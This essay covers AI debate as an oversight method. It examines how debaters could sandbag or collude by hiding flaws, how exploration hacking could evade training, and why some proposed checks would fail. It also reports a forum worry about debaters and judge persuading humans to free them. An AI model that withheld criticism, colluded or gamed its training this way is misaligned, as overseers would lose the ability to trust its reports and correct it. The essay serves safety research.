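# Detecting collusion and deliberate underperformance between AI debaters, with lessons from the courts

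## How AI debate works and how debaters can fail to oppose each other

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, whose verdict decides their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to address a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which becomes a poor guide once people cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good.

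AI debate depends on the debaters really opposing each other. If they share an interest, trade concessions or hold back arguments, the debate still looks like a contest, but the judge learns little from it. Courts have faced the same problem in lawsuits between friends, secret deals between opponents and lawyers who did not try, and they have built safeguards against all of these.

### The protocol on one example

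Irving and his co-authors explain the protocol with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Two debaters first state their answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one resigns, believing that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge then names the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.

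The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing the pros and cons of every destination, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. The debate continues even if the judge feels ready to decide. A judge who stopped at "Bali" might have chosen it for the warm weather without thinking of the passport.

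The debaters receive a zero-sum reward, which means that one gains exactly what the other loses. A recent experiment at Google DeepMind shows what this looks like in practice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a proposer defend a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic attack it, and asked a weaker AI judge for eight separate votes. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. (These rewards add up to one rather than zero, but the best strategies are the same.)

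The rewards feed into reinforcement learning. The model tries many different statements, and training makes the kinds that received higher rewards more likely. Training is usually also self-play, meaning that both debaters are copies of one model, so each faces an equally strong opponent that improves as it does. Kenton and colleagues trained a single Gemini model in both roles, with a different prompt for each. After training, users need only the opening answer. Researchers hope that a model trained against repeated attacks will give answers that could withstand them.

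### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as a question for experiment. They compare debate to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions play on from it, check that they follow the rules and count the score. That game is only one path through an enormous tree of possible games, but when the players are strong, it is evidence about the rest of the tree.

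*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One debater writes a large software change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

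The mathematical argument shows how much work the opponent does. Let H be a quick procedure that stands in for the judge and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Working alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) gives the right answer. One AI system can help by offering a supporting statement x, and the judge then accepts if

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

With an opponent the condition becomes

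there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the best play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors. But it shows precisely where the opposition lies, because Bob is responsible for the "for every reply" part. If he makes a harmless remark instead of a reply that would hurt Alice, the judge is back to checking her statement unaided.

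Experiments give the idea moderate support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, many from a university debate team, argued about short stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With GPT-4 as the debater, the advantage disappeared. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates argued by a much newer model raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this, because in its tests debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

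Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence on training, the subject of the 2018 proposal. Their model learned to fool the judge when trained without a critic, and its answers got worse as its reward rose. When they added a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the model kept its gains. The critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured.

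### Four reasons for a critic's silence

In debate, a judge can treat one side's silence as evidence for the other side's claim. In another game from the 2018 paper, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice describes a pixel and Bob does not reveal it, the judge can believe her, because Bob would have won by exposing a false description. Michael and colleagues found that debaters quoted the story less than single advisers did, and suspect this was because a claim already gains credibility when an opponent leaves it unchallenged.

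This inference fails if Bob had some other reason to keep quiet. Since a normal debate ends with one side resigning, silence for such a reason may not look unusual. If the proposer gives an answer and the critic raises no serious objection, at least four things could have happened.

| What happened | Is the answer flawed? | Could the critic name the flaw? | What does the critic get for its silence? |
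|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | No | There is none | Nothing |
| Inability to find a flaw | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Sandbagging by the critic | Yes | Yes | Nothing from the proposer |
| Collusion by both | Yes | Yes | Silence or a concession in return |

The original design by Irving and colleagues allows honest agreement, since both debaters can argue for the same answer so that neither has to lie. Later versions with a fixed critic role leave less room for this. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still received more reward whenever the judge ruled against the proposer. The critic often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did and instead learned to pick at ambiguities in the wording of the problem. A concession from a critic late in such training is therefore unusual enough to investigate,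 although these were mathematics problems and other subjects may differ. Models can also converge on the same position without colluding. Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would express one position in different words, so they required each to keep to a consistent stance.

When a debater fails to oppose its opponent, inability is hard to rule out as the cause. A dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, breaking an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent knows there is a mistake but cannot find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol so that the critic wins if neither side can locate the flaw. Debaters also often overlook evidence. When judges in the short-story debates chose wrongly, 46% of the time the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, even though the debaters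 were competing for places on a leaderboard and had an incentive to use it.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* treats it as a danger to safety testing, since a model that hides what it can do may pass as harmless. In debate, a sandbagging critic notices a flaw in its opponent's argument and does not mention it. The critic gives up reward by doing so, and can do it without its opponent knowing. A model might sandbag to prevent training from rewarding and strengthening a particular strategy, which researchers call exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of debaters that withhold good counterarguments they do not want people to know about. Its case for safety therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning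 evidence that a model in training is not forgoing substantial reward in this way. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build debaters that sandbag only on some topics, so that researchers can study the behaviour directly.

Collusion is coordination between supposed opponents that benefits them and harms whoever relies on them to oppose each other. In its simplest form, concession trading, each side gives up points or stays silent in return for the other doing the same. Two debaters might arrange this through messages, but copies of one model might also do it without communicating, because each can expect the other to behave as it would.

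To tell these cases apart, an overseer needs evidence from outside the transcript. The overseer could ask the critic about the same answer in another setting, with a reward for finding the truth. Kenton and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose. Their critic learned to sort right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when training rewarded correct sorting, but made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore know more than its debates reveal, and the reason may only be that the judge is hard to persuade. The check could also miss sandbagging, because a model that sandbags in the debate could do the same in the check.

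### What the zero-sum reward prevents

Within a single debate, a zero-sum reward leaves the debaters nothing to bargain over, because whatever one gives up goes to the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) assumes such a reward in its mathematical model and warns that without it, debaters gain a reason to cooperate ("I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me"), possibly at the cost of accuracy. Its examples are a scheme that rewards both debaters when both answers seem good and one that penalises both when the debate is inconclusive.

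Suppose each debater earns a point if the judge approves its answer, regardless of how the other does. Suppose also that both answers are flawed and each debater knows the other's flaw. A debater gains nothing by exposing that flaw and risks having its own exposed in return. If both stay quiet, both earn their point. A well-meaning designer could easily create such a scheme. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because the designers have no independent test of honesty, so the pair could tell consistent lies and still be rewarded.

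Kovařík and Carey also discussed remedies for collusion and other misconduct. An overseer could test whether the debate improved the judge's understanding, as an exam would, or hold a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly. They conceded that the second debate might be harder to judge than the first.

Even if debaters cannot trade within one debate, they might trade across several. Irving and colleagues argue that this does not change the best play, since many zero-sum debates together are still zero-sum. If Bob stays silent on Monday and Alice on Tuesday, each wins once, which is the average result of two even contests. The deal earns them no extra reward, and either could do better by breaking it. But if both care about something besides reward, such as getting two flawed answers past the judge, a balanced trade lets them pursue it without losing any reward on average. Self-play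 makes the problem worse, because one model then receives both rewards, which add up to the same total whatever the judge decides. Training still pushes each role towards winning, but a model that cared only about its combined score would have no reason to argue against itself.

Experiments provide some evidence of that push. Kenton and colleagues also told debaters to mislead the judge. At first the critic missed blatant errors or conceded to bad mathematics. After training, the proposer's accuracy returned to roughly its usual peak, even when the judge was weak and both debaters had been told to mislead it. The critic still won some points by inventing errors. The researchers call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a habit or goal from earlier training.

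Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that debaters in training can settle into uninformative play despite incentives meant to prevent it. An overseer could easily mistake this for collusion. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that opposed debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones, and suggests that developers explore cooperation. However, replacing opposition with cooperation removes the main protection against mutual silence.

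### Feigned opposition in court

Common-law courts, such as those of the United States and England, also rely on opponents to find the truth. Each side has an advocate who tries to win by any means the rules allow, and in theory the two advocates together bring out the best evidence for both sides. Michael and colleagues compare debate to this system and list the standard complaints about it: the better lawyer may win, one side may have far more money, and hostile questioning can distort what a witness knows. Judges in this system mostly do not investigate, so if the opposition is feigned, no one presents the evidence against one side, and the judge is likely to conclude that none exists. The ruling then appears to have been tested by real opposition, and it may affect people who had no part in the case. This is one reason American federal courts require adversity, meaning that the parties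 must have opposing interests.

Michael and colleagues point out that using the same model on both sides of an AI debate can avoid the complaint that one side has the better lawyer. That is an advantage, but a court that found one person behind both parties would probably question whether there was a real dispute between them.

### Three questions for every court safeguard

Whether a legal safeguard could protect AI debate depends on three questions.

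1. What sign does it look for, and would that sign appear in an AI debate? Courts often look beyond the arguments, at who pays the lawyers or what a party stands to gain by losing. Debaters have no fees or bank accounts. In self-play a single model stands behind both sides every time, so common control cannot separate a sham debate from a genuine one.

2. Who notices, and why would they speak up? A lawsuit may have an outsider who stands to lose by it, or an amicus, who is not a party but argues before the court, sometimes at its request. In a basic AI debate only the judge reads the exchange, and the judge is the least capable participant. Kenton and colleagues let their debaters reason in private before speaking, out of sight of the judge and the opponent. The developers could inspect that reasoning or have another AI system do it, but a copy of the debaters might share whatever interest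 kept them quiet.

3. What sanction follows, and does AI training have an equivalent? A court can dismiss a case, reject a settlement or order a new trial. Training has penalties too. Kenton and colleagues replaced a debater's whole reward with −1 if it broke the required format, and took off points for exceeding the word limit. A program can count words, but it cannot easily count the arguments that a debater chose not to make. If a penalty falls only on the collusion that someone detects, training may also favour the collusion that nobody does.

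## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Several AI companies have promised to write safety cases, or something like them, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for a system that learns through debate. The group included Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. Many details in the sketch are hypothetical, because its purpose is to identify the evidence a developer would need but does not yet have. One major gap they found is the lack of evidence that the debaters are not deliberately underperforming.

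Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent is somewhat, but not enormously, better than people at this work. They worry mainly that it might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data or putting false claims in the paper.

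### The four claims

To argue that the agent is safe, the developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. While the system is in use, further training keeps its error rate below a fixed limit.
4. With an error rate below that limit, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm.

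In the first claim, a policy is a model's whole way of playing, across every debate it might enter. Two policies are in equilibrium when neither debater could raise its average reward by switching policies. The equilibrium is "approximate" because switching could still bring small gains, and "global" because the condition covers all alternative policies, not only similar ones.

The second claim depends on the rules of the debate. Buhl and colleagues have in mind the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed against obfuscated arguments, and hope that the best play under it gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long debate covering every argument and counterargument. For the third claim, the developer keeps holding debates about the agent's answers and actions while the agent is in use, and regularly retrains it on the results.

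The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes compared with how many sabotage requires. Suppose, for illustration, that successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the agent would take one bad action on average, far fewer than the 20 it needs. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as the most harmful one possible, because nobody knows which errors the judge will miss.

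If the debaters hold back, the first claim fails and the other three lose their support. The error rate in the second claim applies only to debaters that play close to their best. Without that rate, the developer has no limit to maintain during use and no number to put into the count. The failure would also be easy to miss. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that training has settled by testing whether further training brings diminishing gains and whether the outputs look roughly reasonable. Two debaters that never mention a certain kind of flaw could pass both checks.

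Repeating the debate would not necessarily help either. In the sketch, the developer accepts the agent's final paper only if it survives several separate debates. If each debate had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing a false claim, all five debates would miss it only one time in 100,000. But if the debaters always keep quiet about that kind of claim, five debates are no better than one.

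### Why hiding a flaw costs reward

Buhl and colleagues suggest that an overseer ask whether a debater could earn substantially more reward by playing differently. This question is narrower than whether the debater is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Researchers have struggled to define scheming precisely, let alone test for it. A debater that sees a flaw and hides it loses a debate it could have won, so it gives up reward whatever its reason. Evidence that a debater could not earn substantially more would be the exploration guarantee that the sketch requires.

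This test covers a critic that sandbags alone as well as a pair that colludes, but it requires a judge who mostly rewards the right arguments. If the judge prefers persuasive falsehoods, a debater that has found every highly rewarded argument will be better at deceiving. Buhl and colleagues accept this, and note that exploration guarantees are much more useful to a developer who already trusts the reward.

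### A payoff example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the sketch. Alice and Bob have two debates, and in each a win scores +1 and a loss −1. In the first, Alice argues a falsehood that Bob could expose, and in the second the roles are reversed. The opposing debater wins by exposing the falsehood and loses by staying silent. Each debater also places a positive value v on every flaw that stays hidden, no matter whose it is.

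If Alice and Bob expose each other's flaws, each wins one debate and loses one, no flaw stays hidden, and each scores 0. If both stay silent, each still wins one and loses one, but both flaws stay hidden, so each scores 2v. If only Alice exposes a flaw, she wins both debates and her own flaw stays hidden, so she scores 2 + v. Bob loses both and scores v − 2. The table gives Alice's total first.

| | Bob exposes | Bob stays silent |
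|---|---|---|
| **Alice exposes** | 0, 0 | 2 + v, v − 2 |
| **Alice stays silent** | v − 2, 2 + v | 2v, 2v |

Whatever Bob does, exposing his falsehood turns Alice's loss into a win, worth 2, but she loses one hidden flaw, worth v. Her net gain is 2 − v. If v is between 0 and 2, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by exposing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. With v = 1, for example, mutual silence gives each of them 2 and mutual exposure gives each 0, but if only Alice exposes, she gets 3 and Bob gets −1. If v is above 2, the dilemma disappears, because silence is better whatever the other debater does.

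The dilemma protects the overseer only if the debaters choose independently. If they are copies of one model and each expects the other to choose as it does, they need only compare 2v with 0, so silence is the better choice for any v above zero.

In all of these cases, however, the reward does not include v. The judge gives a reward of +1 or −1, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more. So if Bob ever exposes Alice's falsehood, he earns 2 more than he would have by staying silent, and training should make him more likely to do it again, even if he values hidden flaws at 100. Each debater's average reward is zero whether both stay silent or both expose each other. But mutual silence is not an equilibrium of the game that training rewards, because either debater could raise its total reward over the two debates from 0 to 2 by exposing the other's falsehood.

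The difficulty is the word "ever". Let p be the chance that Bob exposes the flaw on a given attempt. His average reward in that debate is

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

In a simple model of reinforcement learning, training adjusts a number θ that sets this chance through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average push on θ is the slope of the reward, 2p(1 − p). This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so training tends to make exposure more likely. But the push shrinks as p approaches 0. If Bob exposes the flaw once in a thousand attempts, a training run with 100,000 relevant attempts will reward about a hundred exposures. If he exposes it once in a billion attempts, the same run will almost certainly contain no exposures to reinforce.

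Real training has the same weakness. Kenton and colleagues had their model write several independent responses at the same point in a debate, so that training could favour the better ones. If one critique names the flaw and the rest do not, the model learns from the difference in reward. If none of them names it, there may be no difference to learn from. Brown and colleagues point out that a common training algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and they chose a variant that avoids this.

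A debater that wanted to keep hiding flaws would therefore have to avoid exposing them almost every time, even by accident. This is called exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) explains that training can then settle on a policy that earns high reward but systematically avoids the behaviour the developers wanted. High reward therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped hiding flaws.

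### Six ideas for an exploration guarantee

Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for detecting forgone reward. They strongly expect developers will also need new techniques for examining the inside of a model.

The institute's first idea is to train a separate model to predict how much more reward a debater would gain by trying something new. A prediction of almost no gain would be reassuring. But the predictor learns from examples, and if these come from debaters that all avoided the same arguments, it may never learn that those arguments would have earned more reward.

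A developer could also have a model it already trusts write many arguments for the same position, then keep the best one. This shows what more searching can achieve, which sets a minimum for what the debater should manage with more training. If the trusted model finds a winning objection that the debater never raises, the debater is underperforming for some reason. The developer learns less if the trusted model finds nothing, because trusted models are often weaker and might miss subtle flaws that the debater can see.

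Two of the ideas involve looking inside the model. One uses formal heuristic explanations, mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does that are less strict than proofs. The developer would use them to estimate whether training stopped improving the debater because it had reached equilibrium or had left something untried. The other draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn. Researchers would study the structure of the model's weights to see whether some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward. If a small amount of the right data would make a critic much better at winning, the critic may already have had the ability and not used it.

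The fifth idea is to study model organisms. Researchers would build models that deliberately avoid some rewarded strategies, then test techniques for forcing them to explore. If a technique worked reliably, a developer could argue that exploration hacking is unlikely in a real model given the same treatment. The evidence would be indirect, since a model that developed the behaviour by itself might hide it differently from one built for an experiment.

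The sixth comes closest to testing the first claim directly. The developer keeps Alice's policy fixed and trains Bob further to beat her. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, Buhl and colleagues count that as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. In the payoff example, if both debaters had been silent, Alice's reward over the two debates would fall from 0 to −2 once Bob learned to expose her falsehood. If both had already been exposing each other, her reward would stay at 0.

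A steady reward is reassuring only if Bob really tried. If he keeps to the deal during the extra training, Alice's reward stays at 0 and the pair passes the test despite colluding. The developer would need to force Bob to explore, or replace him with a model that has no reason to cooperate with Alice. The test could also miss a debater that was simply losing on purpose. If Bob already exposes Alice while she stays silent, her reward is −2 and cannot fall further. The developer could catch this by also holding Bob fixed and training Alice, whose reward would then rise from −2 to 0. The developer would still need to investigate a change in either direction before calling it collusion, because an honest debater can also improve with more training.

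Buhl and colleagues also suggest searching for "bad contexts", circumstances in which a model would answer differently. They refer readers to Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, which discusses critics that rarely raise a useful criticism. Its suggestions include training such critics on planted or already known flaws, and adding disturbances inside the model to make it harder to avoid useful criticisms precisely. Another is to train a varied group of AI systems on the best attempt that any of them produced, so that if one exposes a flaw, the others learn to do so too. This is appealing as a defence against collusion, because every member of the group would have to hide the flaw.

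None of these ideas yet provides a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to get a robust one and call this a "major gap" in their argument. They also admit that they treat exploration hacking as the main obstacle to equilibrium mostly on a hunch, and they leave the space for evidence blank. Overall, they conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques.

### Collusion between debaters and with the judge

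When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted the sketch on an online forum, several readers doubted that the debaters would stay opponents. One expected the debaters, the AI judge, or all three together to persuade a human to release them from confinement. Another argued that the debate is part of a larger game between the AI systems and the people trying to control them. If the systems want to escape that control more than they want any reward in the debate, cooperation could be their best strategy. In terms of the payoff example, this reader is arguing that v may be very large.

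One of the authors replied that they shared this worry and that exploration guarantees were their answer, since a colluding debater still forgoes reward. If the developer could verify that further exploration would bring no significant gain, this would be "some evidence against this kind of collusion". The argument works even if v is enormous, because the test measures only the judge's rewards. But as the author acknowledged, there is no method yet for doing this verification.

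Collusion with the judge is harder for the sketch to handle. During training in the imagined system, the judge is an AI model that simulates human judgement. Buhl and colleagues consider that it might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of deception and the planning it requires, but leave open whether a good enough judge would pass. On the forum, the author said the sketch does not address this problem much. The author thought exploration guarantees could in principle work here too, and that the judge might be too weak for exploration hacking, since the judge needs only human-level ability in a narrower area.

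The payoff example shows why a guarantee for the debaters would not be enough. If the judge rules against Bob even when he exposes the falsehood, he gets −1 whether he speaks or not. Staying silent loses him no reward, so an overseer checking for lost reward would find nothing wrong. The developer would have to examine the judge separately. If the judge is trained to match human verdicts, it gives up reward when it misreports them. The developer could check for this by having people decide a sample of the same debates, but the check would work only if those people could judge the debates well enough.

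Developers can also limit the judge's opportunities to collude. Kenton and colleagues never updated their judge during training, so it could not learn to cooperate with the debaters. But the judge and the debaters were all Gemini models, so they could have had similar leanings from the start. A jury of different models might reduce that risk. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed different models and personas, but did not improve in panels of a single model. They could not tell whether the models or the personas made the difference, and they were studying mistaken beliefs rather than collusion, though copies of one judge are a poor check on each other in both cases.

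### Is an exploration guarantee any easier than alignment?

The most detailed criticism on the forum came from a commenter who had recently co-written a post on exploration hacking. The commenter thought developers could probably handle some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of capability. But a solution for every case would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people could check, even a secret password that trial and error would never uncover. The commenter thought this would be almost as hard as aligning the model, and that the sketch therefore moves most of the difficulty into the exploration guarantee without reducing it.

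The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, however long they had already trained. This is a practical problem for the retraining test, because if Bob always gets a little better, Alice's reward will always fall a little, and the developer needs a way to decide how large a fall matters.

The password example is a persuasive objection to worst-case guarantees, because training cannot strengthen an argument that it almost never produces. Buhl and colleagues claim less than a worst-case guarantee, however. They restrict the case to a system that is not vastly superhuman, in a setting where a few errors do little damage. There, a developer could tolerate some hidden knowledge as long as the debaters exposed most flaws. The weak point of this restriction is that the errors must not add up. Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop one run of the agent from coordinating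 with the next, but Buhl and colleagues recognise that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. The author on the forum called this fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch.

### Work since the sketch

UK AISI used the sketch as a basis for its research plans. In its research agenda, it proposes to prove what a training process would achieve given enough resources, and to combine those proofs with evidence that real training achieves it. The plan includes ways to reduce sandbagging and exploration hacking. In February 2026, UK AISI announced funding for 60 alignment research projects, totalling £27 million. Its blog listed no post with "debate" or "exploration guarantees" in the title between January and late October 2026.

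Irving and Buhl have continued to publish on related problems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and others on how much human oversight debate requires, and another by Voudouris, Buhl, Irving and others called *AI alignment is a human problem*. They also describe work by Voudouris and two other researchers showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. This research is mostly about the people and models that judge debates, so it is more relevant to the second claim than to the first.

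Other researchers have studied the first claim more directly. *Exploration Hacking* formally defines exploration hacking and classifies the possible strategies by how and why a model limits its exploration. It also describes the pattern each strategy would leave in the reward over time. Brown and colleagues tested exploration hacking in debate itself and found that weaker judges slow the removal of deliberate underperformance, which suggests that the first claim also depends on how good the judge is.

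## An experiment that trained debaters told to hold back

The safety case assumes that rewarding debaters for exposing flaws during training will eventually stop them from hiding flaws. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested this in two experiments on models they had made to underperform on health questions but not on other subjects. Training reduced the underperformance in both experiments, but slowly. The pattern in one of them was neither collusion nor skilful hiding, although it looked at first like one or the other.

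### A critic facing an unreliable judge

The simpler experiment used one-round debates and trained only the critic. A proposer answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering many school and university subjects. It lied on a random half of the questions and told the truth on the rest. The critic, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), had to agree or disagree with each answer. At first, it accepted almost every lie on health questions.

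The researchers used only questions that the critic had answered correctly when they asked it directly. This helps separate sandbagging from inability, because a critic that accepted a lie had already answered the question correctly. The separation is imperfect because they checked each question only once, and a model can guess a multiple-choice answer.

The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except when it accepted a lie about health. The judge then gave it 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for c. At 0.1, nine out of ten of these failures went unpenalised on average. Exposing such a lie always earned 1, while accepting it earned 1 − c on average, so exposing lies was the best policy with every judge. The critic could not disagree with everything, because it would then earn 0 on all the truthful answers.

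The simple model of training from the payoff example suggests why a weak judge would slow the critic's recovery. If p is the chance that the critic exposes a lie, its average reward when the proposer lies is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − p),

and the push towards exposing more lies is c × p(1 − p). The critic started at p = 0.08. There, a perfect judge gives a push of about 0.074, and a judge with c = 0.1 gives a tenth of that. The same model without the modification started at p = 0.56, where a perfect judge gives a push of about 0.25. Even a perfect judge should therefore teach the modified critic slowly at first.

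The results are consistent with this. With a perfect judge, the modified critic exposed 8% of lies about health at first and 58%, 64% and 74% in the last three checks. It was still improving when training stopped after 6,380 steps. As a control, Brown and colleagues trained an unmodified critic with each judge for the same number of steps. With the perfect judge, the control levelled off near 90% long before the end. The gap between the two critics grew steadily as the judge became weaker.

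Each of those last checks used only about 54 questions, so the 74% figure could be off by around 12 points. Still, the upward trend suggests that a perfect judge slowly removes the underperformance rather than only reducing it to some permanent level.

Lowering c reduces the average penalty for accepting a lie, but it also makes the reward more random. Brown and colleagues suspect that the smaller penalty caused most of the effect, though their design cannot prove it. Their view is supported by the fact that the gap kept growing as c fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the randomness, measured as the variance c(1 − c), fell from its maximum to 0.09. In unfinished follow-up work, they removed the randomness by using a judge that never penalises a fixed set of inputs, and recovery was again slower.

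The researchers also tried two real AI judges, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each gave slightly worse results than an artificial judge that caught the same share of lies. This may be because AI judges repeat the same mistakes, though the researchers did not test this. A judge that misses lies at random will eventually penalise silence on any question. But if a judge always misses lies about drug doses, for example, the critic can stay silent about them indefinitely without being penalised.

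### Debates between copies of one model

The other experiment was closer to the original proposal for AI debate. One Qwen model with 30 billion parameters argued both sides in self-play for zero-sum rewards. The proposer gave an answer and defended it, and the critic replied and named the answer it preferred. In longer debates, both could read the earlier turns and then keep their answers, change them or agree. The judge was either a program that checked answers against the correct one or another Qwen model, in one of several sizes.

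The model began training with accuracy near chance in every subject. The researchers then instructed it to hold back on health questions and answer all others normally, which let them distinguish two kinds of failure. If accuracy recovered on neither group of questions, the training was not working. If it recovered on everything except health, the training worked but did not stop the model from holding back.

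Accuracy on other subjects rose towards its normal level, while accuracy on health questions rose much more slowly. Longer debates slowed recovery a little on other subjects and much more on health. These results are averages over eight runs per debate length. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the debaters were successfully hiding what they knew.

Brown and colleagues suspected collusion early on, because each extra turn gives the proposer and critic another chance to settle on the same wrong answer and sway the judge. If the two had been colluding, they should have agreed more often on health questions than on other subjects. They agreed less often, so the researchers ruled collusion out.

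Counting how often the debaters agree is a good test for the kind of collusion the researchers had in mind, but it would miss other kinds. Two debaters could appear to oppose each other by defending different answers while both left out the argument that would settle the question. Such a deal is unlikely here because the debaters often revealed that they were choosing an answer in order to hold back, and the judges penalised them for it. The choice of judge also made little difference, which would be surprising if the debaters had been succeeding by fooling the weaker judges.

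Another possibility was that long debates make learning harder. The model receives one reward at the end, so the more turns a debate has, the harder it is to work out which turns earned the reward. This could explain the small slowdown on other subjects, but probably not the much larger one on health.

### Generalisation splitting

The remaining explanation was about how learning spreads between subjects. A model that gets better at answering history questions usually gets better at health questions too. Brown and colleagues suspected that trying to hold back had stopped this from happening. They call this generalisation splitting, in which a model does something extra in one kind of case, such as reasoning about how to sandbag, and improvements stop carrying over between those cases and the rest.

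Only about 14% of the training questions were on health, which came to roughly 4,600 of the model's 32,768 training debates (256 steps of 128 debates each). If learning no longer spread from other subjects to health, the model's health accuracy would depend on those 4,600 debates alone. Changing the proportion of health questions should then change how fast that accuracy recovered. The researchers therefore tried three proportions, each with and without the instruction to sandbag.

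| Share of health questions in training | With the instruction to sandbag on health | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | Both recover quickly |
| 50% | Both recover at the same, fairly slow rate | Both recover quickly |
| None | Other subjects recover, but health barely improves | Both recover quickly |

The even mixture is strong evidence against successful hiding. The debaters were still told to hold back on health questions, yet they improved on them as fast as on everything else. Debaters hiding their ability well would have given training little to reward, however many health questions they faced. The instruction's effect on learning is clearest in the runs with no health questions. Training on other subjects improved health answers almost as much as training on health itself when debaters had no instruction to hold back, but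 hardly at all when they did.

The researchers think that a debater facing a health question first reasons about how to hold back. When it then chooses an answer, it is working from text unlike anything in its other debates, so the habit of answering correctly does not carry over. Having debaters write a haiku before answering health questions did not produce the same effect, so unusual text alone is not enough. The researchers suspect that the answer has to depend on the earlier reasoning in some way, but they do not fully understand the effect and accept that there may be a better explanation.

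The closest earlier example the researchers know of is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Safety training on text without the trigger did not remove the misbehaviour. In the debate experiment, by contrast, learning failed to spread in either direction, and a prompt was enough to cause the failure. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the prompt.

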